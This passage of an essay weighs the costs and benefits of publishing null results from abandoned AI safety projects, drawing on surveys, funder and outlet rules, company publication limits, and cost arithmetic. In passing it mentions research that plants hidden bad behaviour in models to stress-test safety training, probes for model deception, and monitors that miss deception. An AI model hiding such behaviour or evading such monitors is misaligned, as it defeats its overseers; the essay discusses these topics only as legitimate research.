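|---|---|---|
| Had produced null results | 7,057 | 100% |
| Had shared them, or tried to, in any form | about 4,800 | 68% |
| Had submitted a null paper to a journal | 2,119 | 30% |
| Had their latest null paper accepted | 1,228 | 17% |

(Springer Nature also gives the share of researchers with null results as 53%, although 7,057 is 64% of the sample. It is unclear why the figures differ.)

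The survey counts people rather than experiments, so the 17% in the last row includes someone who had ten null results and published only one. The share of null results that reach a journal is therefore probably much smaller than 17%. Franco and colleagues found a similar percentage in social science, but they counted experiments, and 10 of the 48 with null results (21%) were published.

Springer Nature asked 1,489 researchers why they had not tried to share their null results even though they thought sharing was important. The most common reasons were that journals were unlikely to accept them (69%) and that the researchers didn't know which journal to try (52%). More than a third hadn't known it was possible to publish null results in a journal. Only 13% worried about harm to their careers, and 9% said their institution or funder did not allow them to share null results. Concerns about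 employers therefore seem to stop fewer researchers than concerns about journals, though researchers who expect a rejection have little reason to consider how their employer would react to a publication.

The fear that journals would reject null results was partly justified. Of the 2,119 people who had submitted a null paper, 58% said their latest one was accepted and 37% said it was rejected, about half of the time without review. Some acceptances took a long time. A medical researcher in Denmark described trying 11 more journals over two years after the first rejection, and having to make the paper sound less negative. Springer Nature did not ask how many attempts positive papers need, so the survey can't show how much of this trouble was due to the null result.

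Among the 1,228 authors with an accepted paper, 72% reported a positive outcome and 20% reported a negative one, mostly concerns about their reputation or career. The most common benefits were to research in general, so the 72% is less relevant to employment than it may seem. For example, 39% said their paper had inspired a new hypothesis or method. Only 20% said the paper had helped their own career and 6% said it had harmed it, so at least 74% reported no effect on their career.

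This is mildly reassuring, but these are the authors for whom things went best. Anyone whose null result ended their research career would not have expected to publish again, so they could not be in the sample. The survey also does not show how the same people would have fared with a positive paper.

Some of the written comments describe larger effects. An American physicist showed that a famous group's method was unreliable in some cases and lost a grant as a result. The physicist called the effect on their career "entirely negative", even though other researchers cite the paper often. A materials scientist reported the opposite experience after showing that only false positives were keeping people working on one approach to removing sulphur from coal. Research on the approach almost stopped, so few papers were left to cite the result, but the author gained a reputation for being careful.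 An employer who counted citations would have preferred the physicist. These are anecdotes, and both concern negative results about other people's methods. Reporting that one's own new method failed is less likely to make enemies or end a line of research.

The survey also has figures relevant to Karl and colleagues' argument that unpublished failures lead to wasted work. Of all respondents, 27% had at some time changed their plans to avoid repeating research that had produced null results, and 13% had cancelled planned research for that reason. These figures show that some people act on null results when they hear of them, but they don't show how much time or money this saved.

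There are several reasons to be cautious about applying the survey to machine learning. Springer Nature owns journals that publish null results and would gain from more submissions. People who care about null results were probably more likely to respond. The definition respondents read also included experiments "not significant enough to draw conclusions", so some of these null results were inconclusive. Medicine and biology made up almost half of the sample, only 4% of respondents worked in industry, and the list of subjects had no separate entry for computer science. The main questions were about journals, but machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences.

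Only 9% of respondents knew of incentives or recognition from their institution for publishing null results, and 9% knew of any from their funder. Researchers who knew of some kind of support were slightly more likely to have shared their null results or tried to (72%, compared with 68% of everyone with null results). Springer Nature suggests that support makes a difference, but people who want to publish a null result are also more likely to look for support.

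### What training programmes look for

Many people enter AI safety research through training programmes, and the selection criteria of these programmes give some idea of what the field values. MATS, where Kantamneni and Engels did their work on sparse autoencoders, tells applicants that it selects about 4–7% of them. Mentors look for evidence that applicants can learn quickly, do strong research and "produce meaningful results". Publications, blog posts and open-source projects can all count as evidence, and MATS encourages people to share their findings publicly to build a track record and get good references.

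This advice is about public work in general and does not mention null results. A well-written post about a failed experiment could show that its author does strong research, but whether it would count as a meaningful result depends on the mentor. Neel Nanda, a prominent mentor, co-authored Kantamneni and Engels's paper reporting negative results, so he at least doesn't hold such results against people.

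*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of five cohorts, reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and around 120 received offers. Language models graded the first two stages, and research groups reviewed and ranked applicants only in the third. An applicant's account of a failed experiment may therefore need a good score from a language model before a researcher reads it, and it is unclear how the model would score it.

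The analysis recommends that reviewers continue to consider publication record because it was the most consistent signal across cohorts. However, a related page, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, reports that no single feature strongly predicted mentors' later ratings in all three cohorts it covers. Together, the features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings in the three cohorts. Scores on a coding test helped predict which applicants got in but not how highly mentors later rated them.

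Neither page separates papers that report gains from papers that report failures. Publishing a null result lengthens a researcher's publication record, and a busy reviewer may notice only the length. But a reviewer who reads the paper might penalize it for the null result, as economists did when they rated null studies.

A failed project does not seem to prevent a fellow from continuing in the MATS programme. After the first 12 weeks, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months. According to MATS, selection depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of what the fellow produced, and about 75% of fellows continue. It would be remarkable if at least three quarters of 12-week research projects succeeded, so some fellows are probably getting extensions after a failure.

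Getting a job afterwards is harder. In a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 cohort, MATS reported that participants saw their publication record and funding as the biggest remaining obstacles to a career in AI safety. Mentors thought that 77% of the participants they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference, but that only 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. Employers evidently want something besides papers, which may be contacts and credentials. In the survey of 106 former participants behind *Where do MATS alumni go?*, respondents explaining their later success mentioned these more often than skills they had learned.

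People working on the same problem may read a public null result and get in touch with its author. In the Springer Nature survey, 18% of authors said that publishing a null result had led to a collaboration with another group. That figure comes from journal papers in all fields, and a forum post by an unknown author may well lead to nothing.

Universities hiring in machine learning give the most weight to papers at the main conferences, so a null result at a workshop or on a forum adds little to a candidate's record. Few abandoned projects will produce a main-conference paper, because the bar for the Negative Results category at NeurIPS is high. Safety organisations can more easily take a good blog post into account, and their staff often read the forums where such posts appear. This comparison rests on common experience in the field, and showing how much a null result helps or hurts a candidate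 in either place would require data on hiring decisions.

Some institutions want to change how they judge researchers, and CoARA, a coalition that wants to reform research assessment, has collected ideas for experiments in *Evaluating negative and null results* (2026). One is to give candidates credit for preprints that report null results, which is sensible and easy to try. Another is to treat the ratio of negative to positive publications as a sign of creativity or willingness to take risks, but anyone could raise that ratio by testing bad ideas. Hiring committees don't have to follow either suggestion.

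### What funders ask for

Funders of AI safety research often say they expect failures. In August 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, launched the Transformative AI Fund to support early-stage projects. The fund promises to be "tolerant of failure" and expects most grants to yield little or nothing, with an occasional great success making up for the rest.

The new fund replaces the Long-Term Future Fund, whose managers had decided to step back, as *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, averaging about $42,000. If most of those also came to little, more than 400 grants were disappointing, though not all of them were for research.

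A funder can tolerate failure without asking grantees to write about it. EA Funds plans to publish quarterly reports on some of its grants and why it made them, but it does not ask grantees in its announcement to publish what went wrong. A fund that expects most of its projects to fail is well placed to collect null results. It could, for example, pay for an extra week or two of work so that a grantee could run the missing controls and write a short report.

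Funders may hesitate to publicize grants that produced nothing, partly out of kindness. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) judged how well each of the old fund's early grants had gone. He shared the detailed version with some of the fund's managers but not with the public, because researchers who had produced nothing might feel bad about it, and a public negative review might lead others to treat them poorly. As a result, other researchers and donors can't learn which projects produced nothing. Sempere's concern applies less to a null result that the grantee chooses to publish, since the grantee can then explain what happened.

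Other funders invite negative results about existing methods. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Its favourite topics included "stress tests" of the best current methods for making models safe. Researchers might, for instance, plant a hidden bad behaviour in a model and check whether standard safety training removes it. If it doesn't, they have the kind of negative result the funder wanted.

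The foundation also seems to have used earlier disappointments to choose its topics. It noted that interpretability methods had seldom beaten methods that look only at a model's behaviour, and it asked for applications to realistic tasks. It also wanted research on how models represent concepts to explore approaches other than sparse autoencoders. The hypothetical team with the multi-layer deception probe might have fit the call too, because another topic was how useful probes are for monitoring models. But the summary of topics does not mention null results, so a team whose probe failed would have had to present its project as a test of probes in general.

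The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has stricter terms. It leads the Alignment Project, which governments, companies and charities fund jointly. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and AISI has announced 60 grantees and £27 million for alignment research. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists criteria for the 2025 round, including originality beyond "incremental improvements", clear and tangible outputs, and a team with the track record to deliver. Applicants also list up to five relevant earlier outputs, which can be preprints. A preprint about a null result would qualify, and it might help a newcomer who has nothing else to list.

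AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) lists experiments, code and papers among the acceptable deliverables, so a team can complete its project with a null result. But a team that cannot complete its project must notify AISI, which then holds a formal review. The funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back "unless valid reasons are provided".

Suppose the deception-probe team had a six-month grant and found after three weeks that its probe was no better than the baseline. If it had promised "a comparison of single-layer and multi-layer probes", it could meet the terms of the grant by running the remaining tests and reporting the null result, whereas a promise of "an improved probe" would force it to negotiate with the funder. AISI does not specify whether early evidence that an idea doesn't work is a valid reason to stop. Applicants therefore have good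 reason to promise a fair test instead of a successful result.

Terms like these discourage teams from abandoning projects halfway, which should lead to fewer inconclusive results. They may also keep teams working on ideas they should drop. Teams must send a final report to AISI, which checks whether they met the agreed outcomes, but other researchers may never hear about a failure. AISI decides on publication restrictions case by case, depending partly on where the money comes from.

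One of CoARA's ideas would fit grants of this sort. A funder could state in advance that it will pay the final instalment even if the project yields only null results, provided the researchers publish them. CoARA also suggests protecting time and money for studies whose early results look null, because teams tend to abandon them. Researchers would then write up more of their null results, but the funder would have less money for more promising ideas.

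### Approval inside companies

Researchers at AI companies often need permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, that the company had tightened its publication rules. The scientists said that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy made publishing harder and were meant to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new policies included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals, Investing.com reported in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

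Some of the papers DeepMind reportedly held back contained unwelcome results. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions work in which Google's models performed worse than others. But it also mentions research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which Google might have been glad to publish if its only aim had been to look good. The company may have wanted to avoid public comparisons with its rivals.

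DeepMind's interpretability team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders less than a week before the Financial Times report, but those results did not make a Google product look bad. The team's post shows that the company allows some negative results to be published, and the press reports suggest that those with commercial consequences are harder to publish. None of this shows how many papers the company has stopped, or how many of those reported null results.

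In December 2025 WIRED reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish a different kind of negative finding, economic research that made AI look bad, such as studies of the jobs it might replace. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher at the company, had left in September. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), he wrote in a farewell message of a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team had reportedly left too.

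OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist the year before. In an internal message, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should not avoid hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes, because it was putting the technology into the world. His message is consistent with both the allegation and the denial, since a company can take responsibility by publishing a worrying finding or by waiting until it has a remedy.

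The complaint is about findings that embarrass an employer, which may be positive or null. A study showing that AI destroys jobs would be bad news for OpenAI, but it would be a positive result because the researchers would have found the effect they were looking for. The company would probably be happy to release a study that found no effect on jobs, which would be a null result.

The evidence is also anecdotal. It comes from a few departing employees and unnamed sources, and people who leave in frustration are more likely to talk to reporters. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, made a milder complaint when he left in 2024. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, he wrote that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard for him to publish on everything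 he cared about. This sounds more like the ordinary caution of a large company than a policy against bad news, though both can have the same effect.

A dispute in October 2026 may make employees more careful still. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who said it had punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The case did not concern null results, but anyone wanting to publish a failed safety test now has more reason to ask permission first.

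A company can have a reason to keep a null result secret even when the result embarrasses nobody. If it has spent a month and a large computing budget learning that an idea doesn't work, it gains a small advantage if its competitors have to learn the same thing themselves. This reason for secrecy is weaker for safety research, because companies benefit if their rivals' models are also safe, and weaker still for work on small open models that any university could repeat.

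A long approval process probably stops more null results than outright refusal does. Researchers have good reason to chase several managers for signatures and wait out an embargo when a paper is successful. They have much less reason to do so once they have moved on from a null result to another project, and they may never submit a request for the company to refuse.

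## Whether these outlets give enough reason to write up an abandoned safety project

Someone who drops a safety project has nine main ways to report it. The table follows the 2026 rules. Its entries for extra work and career credit are rough estimates for a project that stopped after a few weeks.

| Outlet | What it accepts | Explanation of the failure | Extra work | Delay | Review | Permanence | Career credit |
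|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I Can’t Believe It’s Not Better, 4 pages | limits of language models; promising ideas that fell short | investigation required, answer preferred | weeks | 4 weeks | double-blind | archival if authors wish | small |
| The same workshop, 2 pages | a challenge and a negative outcome | optional | days | 4 weeks | double-blind | archival if authors wish | very small |
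| *Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP* | negative results about language | a hypothesis is enough | days to weeks | 1 month | peer review | ACL Anthology | small |
| NeurIPS, Negative Results | surprising failures that matter to many people | required, with experiments or proofs | months | 4½ months | peer review | proceedings | large |
| TMLR | any well-supported finding that interests some readers | not required | weeks | 3 to 4 months | peer review | journal | moderate |
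| NeurIPS, reproducibility track | tests of claims published since 2025 | not required, but more than a simple check | weeks to months | TMLR's, plus the wait for the conference | TMLR's, then a check of scope | journal | moderate |
| arXiv | any scientific paper | not required | days | days | moderators only | permanent identifier | small |
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | almost anything on AI safety | not required | hours to days | hours to days | votes and comments | while the site lasts | small, mostly within AI safety |
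| Company blog | employees' own work | not required | hours to days | depends on approval | colleagues | while the company keeps it | small, mostly within AI safety |

The outlets that require more extra work mostly bring more career credit. TMLR is a partial exception because it offers a journal publication without requiring an explanation of why the method failed. It is probably the best choice for someone who has a careful null result but can't explain it.

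Only the Negative Results category and the longer ICBINB format require authors to look for the cause of a failure, but most outlets reward those who find it. ICBINB has a prize for the clearest explanation, TMLR's reviewers ask what readers can learn, and forum readers are more likely to believe an unknown author who can say what went wrong. This preference is sensible because an explanation helps readers predict whether their own version would fail too, while a bare report covers only the models and settings the author tried. But the preference discourages people who have already lost interest in the idea.

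The outlets also differ in how soon others read the work. NeurIPS (2026) released its reviews on 22 July, 11 weeks after the submission deadline, whereas a forum post can get comments the same day, or none at all. Authors can sometimes have both speed and permanence. Insights, for example, accepts papers that have already appeared as preprints.

The founders of the new Alignment journal think that no existing outlet serves safety researchers well. In *an alignment journal features and policies*, they object that workshops do not provide formal publications that help a career, and that experts seldom read forum posts closely unless the posts are very popular. The objection to workshops is too broad, since Insights and ICBINB both offer archival publication. The founders plan to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and to publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths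 and weaknesses. Readers of a null result could learn from the summary whether an expert thought the test was adequate. The founders also want a modest bar for acceptance, with awards for the best papers, which is encouraging for researchers with ordinary failures to report. But they favour work that improves scientific or conceptual understanding, so here too a paper that explains why a project failed would do better than one that only reports the failure.

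### What a write-up costs and what it saves

Most of the benefit of a write-up goes to other people. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that writing up a failed idea takes 60 hours. Five other teams would each spend 200 hours on the same idea, and each has a 30% chance of reading the report before it starts. The expected saving is

5 × 200 × 0.3 = 300 hours,

so the field gains 240 hours overall. The author spends all 60 hours and gets almost none of the 300 back.

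If one other team would have tried the idea, a 30% chance of that team reading the write-up would save 200 × 0.3 = 60 hours on average, as many as the write-up takes. With five such teams, a 6% chance of each reading it would be enough. If nobody else would have tried the idea, the 60 hours spent writing would save no time. Authors can seldom be sure whether others would try it, but they can ask a few colleagues whether they have considered it.

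Researchers can use the same arithmetic to choose an outlet. A forum post that takes 10 hours and has only a 10% chance of reaching each team still saves 100 hours on average, or ten for each hour of work, compared with five for the longer report. Turning the project into a paper for the Negative Results category might take 500 hours, and the five teams could save at most 1,000 if they all read it in time. If they start at random times over the coming year, about two of them will have begun before NeurIPS announces a decision on a paper submitted today, too early for the paper to save them the full time. That much work makes sense only if the paper teaches people more than to avoid one idea, which is roughly what NeurIPS requires.

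So far the example assumes that the null result is right. Suppose instead that the idea might have worked with better settings, and that a success would be worth 2,000 hours to any team that achieved it. A team that reads a mistaken report and gives up saves 200 hours but loses 2,000. If *w* is the chance that the report is wrong, the net benefit in hours is

5 × 0.3 × (200 − 2,000*w*) − 60 = 240 − 3,000*w*.

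The net benefit becomes negative once *w* exceeds 8%. In the earlier example of 100 ideas, about 2% of the null results were wrong when the tests were good and few of the ideas were promising, which gives a net benefit of about 170 hours. With weak tests of promising ideas, 39% were wrong, and publishing would give the field a net loss of more than 900 hours. Careful readers would limit the damage by ignoring a weak test, but then the report wouldn't save them any time.

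Authors can reduce the effort and risk of a write-up by claiming little. The blogger boristhebrave (2025), on a sabbatical to learn about AI safety, announced a single write-up of several projects in *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, including only those that "still have something to say". Readers can tell from the title not to expect finished research, and covering several failures together takes less time than writing a separate report on each.

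Even with these outlets, authors gain little personally from writing up a null result. Springer Nature's survey suggests that publishing one usually has no effect on a career, so for most abandoned projects the personal benefit justifies a short post at most.

### How safety research differs

AI safety is a small field concentrated around San Francisco and London, and many of its researchers know each other. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said that one reason safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine learning venues was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People in that position can warn each other about a failed idea with a short message, so a public report is less valuable to them.

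However, private messages don't reach newcomers, who are probably the most likely to repeat a failure that insiders already know about. There are many newcomers; applications to MATS rose about 20-fold in three years. Publishing the failure doesn't guarantee that they will hear of it, either. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability rediscover methods already in the literature.

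Many safety researchers also think they have little time. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects human-level AI to take off within two years might feel that "we can't be standing around writing". Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

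These are good arguments for avoiding slow outlets, but they give little reason to skip the write-up altogether. If time is short, each of the 300 hours that other teams would waste is as valuable as each of the author's 60. Short timelines justify not writing up the project only if the savings would come too late to matter.

Safety results may also go out of date with each new model. A probe that fails on this year's models might work on next year's if they represent deception differently. On the numbers above, a report could do more harm than good once there is an 8% chance that newer models have made it wrong without readers realising. Authors can guard against this by giving the date and the exact model versions they tested. An explanation also tends to stay useful longer than the result alone. If the hypothetical team's multi-layer probe failed because the extra layers repeat the same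 information, someone with a new model can check whether they still do.

Safety researchers also get null results that matter to people outside the field. For example, they may test whether a model deceives its users and find no sign that it does. If they publish only when they find something alarming, policymakers will overestimate the danger. One group of researchers, quoted by Transformer, warns that people who worry about AI may read too much into apparently "rogue" behaviour, much as researchers overestimated the language abilities of apes some 50 years ago.

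Companies may select in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. A former employee described policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering, and said this influenced which projects people were willing to start. The two biases affect different findings by different people, so there is no reason to think they cancel out.

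Jess Riedel, a founder of the Alignment journal, sees selective reporting as a wider problem than the unfair rejection of negative results. Riedel writes that journals would have to require preregistered experiments to prevent it, and that this is a collective-action problem. A journal that imposed the rule alone would probably lose authors to its rivals.

Null results about danger also need especially good tests. A model may show no deception because it is honest, or because the test gave it no reason to deceive anyone. Being reassured by such an inconclusive result could do much more harm than wasting 200 hours on a bad probe.

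### The case for withholding

Some people think that alignment research should not be public at all. Leake (2024), in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI*, assumes that researchers must learn how to make superintelligent AI safe before anyone builds it. The people trying to build it are more numerous and have more money, and nearly any insight into AI can help both groups, so Leake thinks that publishing one usually helps the builders more. Leake includes research that makes AI easier to understand or more helpful, because anyone can use it.

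Leake also rejects two common excuses for publishing, arguing that even a small contribution to dangerous AI is harmful and that drawing attention to an idea that is already public can make things worse. Researchers should therefore, in Leake's view, share their work only with people they trust, or keep it to themselves. Leake accepts that this would slow alignment research, but would exempt some work, such as research on what goals an AI should have.

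Several researchers replied under the essay that ideas for making AI more capable are harder to find than Leake assumes. AI companies already have more ideas than they can test, and they tend to ignore those without strong experimental evidence.

One commenter roughly estimated the trade-off. Suppose that more than ten times as many people work on making AI more capable as on making it safe, and that both groups are equally good. Capabilities would then advance less than 10% faster if every safety researcher switched to capabilities work, but safety research might slow down by half if they all stopped publishing. Another commenter objected that safety work sometimes helps capabilities far more than its share of researchers would suggest. Their example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements, which helped OpenAI turn text predictors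 into a widely useful product. The first commenter doubted that this example supported the objection.

The calculation is persuasive about typical research, but it relies on averages, so it cannot rule out a rare idea that does great harm. An abandoned safety project is unlikely to contain such an idea. A report that a safety method failed does not show anyone how to build more capable AI, and it saves time for people building such AI only if they would have tried the same method.

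The case for withholding a failure is stronger when publishing it would expose a weakness in a safeguard already in use. If a team finds that a company's monitor misses certain kinds of deception, it should tell the company before publishing. Publishing the failure of a probe that nobody uses would not expose such a weakness.

### Proposed remedies

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, MATS participant Aaron Scher considers a register of planned safety experiments that would guarantee publication. Scher points out that the register could also reveal dangerous ideas. If it left them out, the gaps might show a novice where to look. Researchers who had registered an experiment might feel bound to publish a dangerous result, and if they didn't, their silence would be a clue. Scher suspects that the argument about gaps proves too much, since it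 counts against any clear map of the field.

The practical problems are more serious. The register would miss private work, and most researchers would have to join, though they have little reason to do so before others do. Its effect on the variety of research is also uncertain, because people might copy registered projects or use the register to avoid repeating a bad idea. Scher suggests two easier measures, which are small grants for writing up negative results and public support from well-known researchers.

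Small grants would pay authors for work that mostly benefits others. At $50 an hour, the 60-hour report would cost $3,000, or $10 for each hour it is expected to save. That is small compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 that the founders of the Alignment journal estimate a typical US research paper costs to produce. They are willing to spend about $3,000 per paper on reviewers alone.

The difficulty would be deciding which failures to pay for. If a funder paid for all of them, people could make money from ideas they never expected to work. It could instead limit the grants to projects it had already funded and pay only after the author had run agreed checks for bugs and poor settings.

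*Reproducibility* recommends more funding for workshops that encourage negative results. This would help people who have already written a paper and need somewhere to present it. But Insights receives few submissions, which suggests that the main shortage is of papers rather than places to send them.

Public support takes senior researchers almost no effort, and Neel Nanda's involvement probably helped the negative results on sparse autoencoders get attention. But praise doesn't give a junior researcher 60 free hours to write up a project. Senior researchers could probably do more by asking job applicants about a project that failed and giving them credit for a good account of it.

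Other proposals would make reports quicker to write. Chauhan suggests a standard machine-readable record for null results, with seven fields. The hypothetical deception-probe team might fill it in like this, with invented results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | combining several layers raises AUC by at least 0.03 over a one-layer probe |
| Protocol | two named models, 900 deceptive and 900 honest answers for each, equal tuning for both probes |
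| Outcome | no gain on either model |
| Effect size | 0.00 on both |
| Confidence interval | −0.02 to 0.02 for each model |
| Preregistration | none |
| Provenance | authors, date, code and logs |

A team with organised notes could complete the form in about an hour. The confidence interval is especially useful because it excludes the gain of 0.03 that the team had hoped for. But the form lacks a field for evidence that the test could have succeeded, such as an artificial signal that the probe found. It would also help to know why the team stopped, since a team that ran out of money may have given up on a promising idea.

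Chauhan wants to collect these records in databases similar to ClinicalTrials.gov, where medical researchers register their trials. But they register largely because laws and journals require it, and nobody requires the same of people who run small experiments on language models. Lee concedes that "a failure publication system that no one uses solves nothing".

### AI as a reader of null results

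People have good reason not to publish failed experiments if finding a relevant one takes longer than repeating it. Lee argues that language models have reversed this by making the search fast. If AI search raised each team's chance of finding the 60-hour report from 30% to 80%, the expected saving would rise from 300 hours to 800. This supports publishing short, rough reports, provided they contain enough detail for a model to find and compare them.

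Lee also claims that models overestimate how often experiments succeed because they learn from a biased literature, and that failure reports would correct this. Lee has not tested either claim but proposes an experiment for each. In the first, models would read the plans of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and estimate each trial's chance of success. In the second, some models would also receive related successes, related failures or both, and in one version the failures would come with an analysis of their causes. Lee expects successes alone to make predictions worse.

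These experiments would be useful, but the results of a completed trial may already be in a model's training data. Researchers would need to use trials that finished after the training data ends, or they might measure the model's recall instead of its judgement.

Lee reports that one team improved a language model's predictions of chemical reactions by including failed reactions in its training, and that another improved a generative model using only failed attempts. These results are encouraging, but it is usually clear whether a chemical reaction worked. An abandoned safety project is harder to learn from because even its author may not know whether the idea or the code was at fault. Lee would label such cases as ambiguous, separate from flawed experiments and from sound experiments that found nothing. Nobody has shown that authors could apply these labels consistently.

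To measure the bias in the literature that AI research systems learn from, Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are really true).

For psychology this gives 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Chauhan then multiplies the gap by 1.4 for biased searching, 1.3 for overconfident writing and 1.2 for automated reviewers biased toward positive claims. The result is 1.22. Because a difference between two shares cannot exceed 1, Chauhan calls the result an index and not a probability.

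The calculation does not show that AI makes the distortion worse, because Chauhan assumes that each multiplier is greater than 1, which guarantees that their product is too. The multiplier for searching also rests partly on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results get published more often than null ones. That bias already contributes to the gap of 0.56, so Chauhan seems to count it twice.

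Some of the individual problems are better established. Chauhan cites a study in which a version of ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other concerns. None of the assessments mentioned the retractions or concerns. In another study, language models' summaries of scientific research overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The first finding suggests that publishing a null result may not be enough, because an AI system can overlook a public warning.

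An AI system can also revive a discredited idea without making anything up. Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using willpower leaves people with less of it. A large preregistered study found little support for the theory, but a system that retrieved only the earlier papers could propose new treatments based on it. Similarly, a research agent might propose a multi-layer deception probe if it found no record that anyone had tried one.

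### AI as an author of null results

AI agents now do some alignment research at least as well as people. Anthropic gave agents ten known alignment failures to fix. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop theirs. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the agents off with human ideas did not improve their performance.

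Agents that search for methods in this way presumably try many that fail. They can record each failure with almost no extra work, and the AI Scientist's workshop submission suggests that some of the reports would be publishable.

However, old null results also become less valuable when experiments take less human work. If agents reduce each team's attempt from 200 hours of human work to 10, the report in the illustration saves only 15 hours, so it isn't worth spending 60 hours on. It may still be worth publishing if an agent can write it and a person can check it in an hour or two. Null results that required an enormous computing budget will probably stay useful for longer, since the experiments will still be expensive to repeat.

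Most outlets are not ready for large numbers of machine-written reports. TMLR requires papers to communicate clearly to human readers, and its view is that a paper written entirely by current AI systems is unlikely to do so. LessWrong's moderators tightened their rules in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, which asks authors to put AI-written text in marked blocks. Posts that appear to contain too much of it outside those blocks are automatically rejected, even if they come from established users. New users whose posts consist mostly of such blocks are unlikely to be approved. The Alignment journal's founders intend to let authors use language models freely but hold them responsible for what they submit.

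A database designed for machines would be a more natural place to record an agent's failures, but someone would still have to check that the entries were reliable. Under the illustration's numbers, a report with more than a 10% chance of being wrong does more harm than good, even if it took no effort to write.
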